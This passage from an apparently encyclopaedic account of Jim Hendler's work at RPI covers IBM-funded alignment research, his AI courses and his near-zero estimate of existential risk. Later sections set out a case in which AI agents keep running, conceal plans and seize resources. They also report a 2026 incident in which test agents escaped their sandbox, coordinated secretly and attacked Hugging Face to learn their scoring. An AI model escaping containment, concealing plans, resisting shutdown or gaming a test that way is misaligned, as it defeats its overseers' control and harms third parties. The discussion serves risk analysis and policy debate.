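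To get training data, they gave a larger model, Falcon-40B, some written principles and five worked examples, and had it generate over 100,000 questions for each pair, with a bad and a good answer to each. The question in one example is whether men or women make better parents. The bad answer is men, because they head the household, and the correction is that both can be loving parents. Another example has a good answer already ("Blue", to a question about the sky), so that the model also learns when to leave an answer alone.

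Ngweta and colleagues explain why a small model might be enough by describing a language model's output as

φ(x) = f(x) + Σ θₖTₖ(x)

where f(x) is the content of the answer to question x, each Tₖ is a style, such as politeness, and θₖ is how strongly the model tends towards that style. Learning f takes a vast amount of knowledge. An aligner takes the content as given and learns only a style, which is much easier.

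They asked GPT-4 to compare the corrected answers with those of other systems. The table gives the share of comparisons that their best set of aligners won when correcting answers from Meta's Llama-2-70B. BeaverTails is an outside set of safety test questions. They used the four categories closest to what they had trained for.

| Opponent | Researchers' own test questions | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
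| Llama-2-70B, uncorrected | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, aligned by Meta | 66.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, corrected by a rival aligner | 64.6% | 39.1% |

Beating Meta's own aligned version was a good result for a method that needs few resources. But on BeaverTails, the model that Jiaming Ji and colleagues described in *Aligner* (2024) beat every version the RPI and IBM team tried. That model was larger, and its training data came from people and GPT-4. As a judge, GPT-4 may therefore have favored it, though GPT-4 preferred the RPI and IBM system on the team's own questions. Ji's model also needs no separate inspector, because it learned to make smaller changes to answers that are already good.

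The aligner for factual accuracy was the weakest of the three. Used alone, its best version won only 52% of comparisons with the uncorrected Llama-2-70B. The equation suggests this is because a false statement is a fault in the content, and an aligner that has learned a style can't supply the missing fact. The researchers wrote that correcting invented facts might need more powerful aligners. No people judged the answers, and all the models are now several generations old.

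### Hendler's own project and the work on agents

Hendler is listed as an investigator on only one project, "Explainable Transfer Learning" (2023), which he led with Christopher Sims of RPI and four IBM researchers, including Pin-Yu Chen. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to help with another. For example, a hospital might adapt a model trained on adults' scans for use with children, for whom it has few scans. Doctors would then want to know which patterns learned from adults the model still relies on, since some may not hold for children. The title suggests the project addressed such questions, but the list gives no description or results, so it is weak evidence of Hendler's own contribution to trustworthy AI through the collaboration. The studies he co-wrote on toxicity and on human explanations are better evidence.

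The three projects counted for 2026 all concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools or other agents. Gittens and four IBM researchers are working on the "holistic alignment" of such systems. A holistic approach matters because agents that each follow their own rules can still do harm together. For example, one agent allowed to read medical records and another allowed to send emails could together send a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person. Checking each agent's answers separately, as the 2024 aligners would, might miss this.

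Lei Yu, who led the 2024 project on privacy, is working with IBM on classifying agents' failures and identifying their causes. Identifying the cause is hard because a mistake at the third step may become visible only at the thirtieth. Mohammad Mohammadi Amiri's project, "AI Safeguards Using Agentic AI", seems to involve using agents to guard other AI systems. If so, how well this works will depend heavily on whether the agents make the same mistakes as the systems they monitor.

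### What IBM's involvement brings

The clearest benefit of IBM's involvement is the chance to work with its people. IBM researchers co-wrote both of the main papers described above, and students worked in the company's laboratories. RPI also hosts an IBM quantum computer under a separate agreement, and several FCRC projects have used it, but research on fairness or alignment rarely needs one. The two papers did not need IBM's own AI models either, because Xia's group simulated its votes and Gittens's group used models that anyone could download.

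IBM also helps decide which questions the programme studies. Half of FCRC's six-member steering committee comes from IBM, and each track has one leader from IBM and one from RPI. Every project on the list up to 2025 has an IBM investigator, as does every trust project in 2026. A professor with a good question about AI ethics that interested nobody at IBM would presumably need other funding. RPI's *Information Session for 2025 Project RFP* (2024) invited joint proposals to advance AI algorithms, hardware and semiconductors "for the benefit of society". It did not mention trust, though the full call was accessible only with an RPI login.

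Such arrangements are common in IBM's university partnerships. MIT-IBM's *Call for Proposals* requires an investigator from each side. Technical leaders from IBM and the university choose the priority areas together at the IBM-Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute (2024).

There is no documented case of IBM suppressing or changing a finding at RPI, which would be different from influencing the choice of topics. The National Science Foundation also funded both groups, and Xia had a gift from Google. Ngweta and colleagues published every comparison in which the rival aligner beat theirs, although they still described their BeaverTails results as impressive.

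But neither paper tested anything that IBM sells, so neither shows how the collaboration would handle a result that embarrassed the company. None of the 26 counted entries names an IBM product to test, and none mentions accountability. IBM may have steered researchers away from these subjects, or the professors, most of whom work on technical problems, may never have proposed them. Only the rejected proposals could settle that, and RPI and IBM have not published them.

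## The Future of Computing Institute and teaching AI's effects on society

While directing the IBM collaboration, Hendler became founding director of an institute that planned to award degrees as well as do research. RPI launched it on 21 June 2022 as the Institute for Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Computing (DAIC). According to RPI's *Rensselaer Announces Institute for Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Computing* (2022), DAIC aimed to become the country's main academic centre for new kinds of computing. These included hybrids of conventional, quantum and "neuromorphic" computers, the last of which are designed to imitate networks of nerve cells. DAIC would work with 13 existing centres at RPI, including IDEA.

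That November, under its new president, Martin Schmidt, RPI renamed DAIC the Future of Computing Institute (FOCI). In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute Establishes the Future of Computing Institute*, Malatino (2022) described it as a place where engineers and scientists would work with business leaders and humanities experts. The 2024 reorganisation put FOCI in charge of RPI's supercomputer and IBM quantum computer, which the university's information services division had previously managed.

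The stated aims changed along the way. The last row of this table comes from RPI's *John Kolb*, a profile of FOCI's present head.

| Statement | Main purpose | Ethics and policy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | New kinds of computing; graduate degrees | Only in a quotation from Hendler |
| November 2022 | Computing research on global challenges such as energy, climate and health | "Special attention" to ethical, policy, economic and social impacts |
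| 2024 | Running the large computers; uniting RPI's research computing groups | Not mentioned |
| Current role of FOCI's head | Planning for supercomputing, AI, quantum computing and cybersecurity | Not mentioned |

RPI never announced that it had dropped the ethical aim, and IDEA's website still uses the wording from November 2022. But none of these statements mentions a study, course or staff member that FOCI devoted to ethics or policy. RPI's staff directory lists six people at FOCI, with job titles in research engineering, quantum computing and administration. FOCI's role now seems to be providing computing power, and any teaching Hendler has done since 2024 on the social effects of AI has probably been elsewhere in the university.

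Hendler left the directorship around the middle of 2024. RPI still called him director when it reported his election to the board of the public radio station WAMC that May. WAMC's *Artificial Intelligence 8/7/24* (2024) called him "founding director" in August, but RPI had used that title since 2022, so the title does not prove that he had already left.

### Why computing students need ethics

At the launch, Hendler said that industry, government and universities badly needed students who could apply new computing technology to hard problems. He added that these students must understand the ethical and policy implications of using AI and data in systems that make decisions. The announcement did not include his reasons, but one example he gave in a later interview, police use of face recognition, suggests what they might be.

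Suppose the police compare a shop camera's picture of a thief with a million driving-licence photos, using software that wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. The search will return about ten innocent people. If the thief has no licence, everybody on the list is innocent. A programmer can shorten the list by requiring a closer match, but the software will then miss more real offenders. If the error rate is three times higher for one ethnic group, members of that group will appear on the list far more often than their share of the population would suggest.

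A programmer who knew only that the error rate was 0.001% might think the software was accurate enough to justify an arrest. Choosing how close a match to require is an ethical decision, because it means weighing harm to innocent people against crimes left unsolved. Whether the police may arrest someone based on a match alone is a policy decision. Someone who has studied only the software is poorly prepared to advise on either.

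This kind of teaching has a limited effect because programmers rarely decide how the police use the product. A graduate can warn a customer, but the customer can ignore the warning. Hendler therefore emphasized regulation more in his interview.

### The planned degree and the courses

FOCI's degree was slow to start. At the 2022 launch, Hendler spoke of a new interdisciplinary programme for PhD students. In January 2024 he told RPI that "we're launching" a programme on combining AI with other emerging technologies, probably the same one. Later that year, however, RPI's president wrote that Hendler would keep working with the provost, the university's chief academic officer, on "how and where to stand this up".

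There is no record that the degree has opened since. RPI did not mention it when announcing Hendler's Feigenbaum Prize in March 2025. RPI's current profile of him lists special adviser to the provost among his posts but does not mention the degree either. This does not prove that the plan failed, because a university can open a degree without a press release.

The closest programme RPI has announced is an MBA in AI and advanced computing, which it launched in July 2025 with electives that include data policy and cognitive science (RPI, 2025). The degree trains managers rather than doctoral researchers, and RPI did not connect it with Hendler or FOCI.

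RPI's *HASS Topics Courses*, a list of new and occasional courses in the humanities and social sciences, includes two taught by Hendler. In spring 2025 he taught the history of AI from a draft book by Eugene Charniak, an early AI researcher who had recently died. The course followed a split between two approaches to AI, one based on computing power and data, the other on human cognition and symbolic reasoning. Students could count it towards a degree in science, technology and society, but the course description mainly covers the technology and its limits.

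The second course, in spring 2026, was on AI alignment and comes closest to what Hendler had called for in 2022. He designed it for students already working on a project that used AI. They presented their research to one another and heard lectures, some from visitors. The course description defines alignment as encoding human values and goals into AI models to make them helpful, safe and reliable, and applies the idea to any system that works with people or produces results for them. This definition is broad enough to cover both a medical chatbot that gives careless advice and an agent that resists being switched off, so the title alone does not show that Hendler taught students about catastrophic risk.

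The format makes sense because students who have to examine their own system can't leave ethics to others. But the course was an elective that required Hendler's permission, so it can't have reached many of RPI's students. The description lists no readings or assignments.

Hendler's colleagues taught related subjects. Selmer Bringsjord's course in autumn 2024 covered logic-based AI, partly as a way to build systems whose ethical behaviour a person can formally verify. Andrew Fitzgerald taught a course on misinformation in spring 2025, and RPI then added it to the regular catalogue. Hendler's two courses were still listed as topics courses.

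Both count towards a minor in the cognitive science of AI. According to RPI's *Cognitive Science of Artificial Intelligence, Minor*, the program will train students to reflect on the technology's ethical and societal impacts, and "Ethics of AI" is one of eight possible topics. As acting head of cognitive science, Hendler has some responsibility for teaching in the field, but RPI does not say that he designed the minor.

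### A data requirement for every undergraduate

Hendler had little to do with the part of RPI's curriculum that reaches most students. In March 2018 the university announced that all undergraduates would have to show "data dexterity", the ability to use varied datasets to solve real problems. According to RPI's *Rensselaer Introduces First in the Nation “Data Dexterity” Requirement* (2018), each student takes one course on the foundations of data modelling and analysis and another within their own subject. RPI put the new material into existing courses so that nobody would need extra credits. NAICU's *How One University Wants to Teach Students to Use Data* (2018) gave autumn 2019 as the starting date.

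The Faculty Senate approved the requirement, which was part of a wider reform led by the Senate's curriculum committee. Lee Ligon, a biologist, chaired the Core Curriculum Committee. Kristin Bennett, a mathematician at IDEA, did much of the groundwork. She led a three-year pilot, funded by the National Science Foundation, that created a course called Introduction to Data Mathematics. The course taught the necessary algebra, calculus and statistics together, so students could start analysing data years earlier than usual. Hendler, then IDEA's director, said he was "really excited" that all undergraduates would encounter data analytics and machine learning, but he did not mention ethics.

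RPI said that students would learn about the ethics and policy of using and misusing data, and Shirley Ann Jackson, then president, named ethical use among the skills that every graduate would have. The amount of ethics students are taught probably varies by course. The first two objectives in RPI's *Proposing a Data Intensive (DI) Course*, the registrar's guidance for professors, are about modelling, analysing and interpreting data. An independent review found that Bennett's pilot had widened students' career plans, but the findings RPI published do not cover whether it changed how they thought about misusing data.

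### Hendler's view of the risks

Hendler set out his views on AI risk most fully in the January 2024 interview. He considered the possibility that AI is an existential threat (one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) "near zero", but did not explain how he reached that estimate. He was more concerned about military AI in the hands of non-governmental groups, though he thought such weapons either did no more than conventional ones or still needed people to deploy them.

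He thought the biggest risks came from unregulated uses, and said that "regulation must catch up with use." Deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound) were becoming cheaper to make and were mostly legal. His example was a 2023 fake showing the Pentagon being bombed. Stock prices fell before people realised it was false, and some kept believing it afterwards. He also described the mistaken arrests from face recognition, and said that some developers had used the excitement about language models to avoid publicity for other kinds of AI.

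Hendler had long held this position. According to an undated Emerj interview from his years as IDEA's director, he thought it was premature to fear that AI would threaten human existence, and he wanted more thought about how people and AI could work together.

It is unclear whether he still holds this view, since the 2024 interview is his latest clear statement of it. He took listeners' questions about AI on the radio in August 2024 and again on 24 February 2026, according to WAMC's *Artificial Intelligence with Jim Hendler 2/24/26* (2026), and WAMC's *Jim Hendler* lists ten appearances on its news panel. The station's web pages do not include what he said. RPI's March 2025 announcement quotes him only about the prize.

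### The case against "near zero"

Many of the people who worry about extinction begin their argument with an AI agent that has an ordinary goal and no hatred of humanity. Such an agent is usually more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, gets more computing power and conceals any plan that people would stop. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because they can follow from pursuing almost any goal. If the agent also plans better than people do, they may find out too late to correct it. It could then take over resources that people need to live, simply because those resources were useful to it.

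Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, has given similar warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw superintelligent systems as a possible existential threat, particularly because of their potential for self-preservation and deception. By January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin", because he thought his latest research pointed to a technical solution. The same month, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Handelsblatt that companies should have to prove that very advanced AI is safe and beneficial (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). He conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, went further and called for a ban.

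None of them depends on extinction being likely. If the chance were one in a thousand, which many people would call near zero, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would still be eight million. Hendler would need either a much smaller figure or a reason to think the danger will be easy to see and stop. But nobody can measure a probability like this, and a policy that tried to rule out every imaginable disaster would forbid almost everything. The argument therefore depends on whether each of its steps is realistic.

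In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject treating AI as a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent being. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. If they are right, Hendler's priorities make sense, because the harm will come mostly from how people use the technology. But the comparison with electricity gets weaker if AI agents come to plan and act independently over long periods.

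### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped from the test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

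This was a loss of control in the sense that the agents did something their developer had not intended and OpenAI did not stop them before they harmed another company. It also supports the early steps of the argument above, because pursuing a goal as trivial as a test score led the agents to cooperate in breaking into a real company.

To cause extinction, AI agents would also have to keep operating while people tried to shut them down, acquire a means of killing on a global scale, and defeat everyone who resisted. The break-in is not evidence that the agents could do any of this or were trying to. OpenAI was able to report the incident to the public and regulators afterwards. The incident is a reason to take extinction more seriously than before, because a necessary step has now happened on a small scale, but it does not refute Hendler's estimate.

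It is a stronger objection to his list of the main risks. Deepfakes, wrongful arrests and misused weapons are all harms that people cause with AI, but nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A list written today should include AI systems that cause harm while pursuing goals their developers gave them, even if the chance of extinction is near zero.

### General models and regulation

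Hendler also predicted in 2024 that AI's main impact would come from specialisation. He said general language models made major mistakes, while models trained on one field's materials were beginning to show significant ability. He expected the specialised models to make legal assistants and nurse practitioners more productive, so that more people could afford their services.

The evidence at the time, including the mental health study he co-wrote, supported his view. General models have improved enormously since then. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In software, at least, general models have had a much larger effect than he expected. Specialisation may still matter in law or nursing, but it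 can now mean giving a general model a firm's documents and tools instead of training a separate model.

Hendler's "easy" prediction, that regulation would progress, has held up better. He had pointed to New York State's guidelines for the use of AI and to discussions at the United Nations. By 2026 the European Union had an AI Office, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to it. LawAI, however, cited assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Scholars discussed what governments should do in Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026) and at a forum covered in Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue,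 who should keep it in check?* (2026).

Hendler thinks AI needs regulation, as do some of the people who fear it most. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, told R&D World that companies wrongly present regulation as the brakes on AI, when it is "like the steering wheel".

They may still want different laws. Hendler asked for regulation to catch up with *use*, which suits deepfakes and face recognition because the harm comes when somebody uses a finished product. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests, so a law that covered only how customers use AI would not have applied. Regulators who want to prevent another such incident will also need rules for how companies develop and test models.
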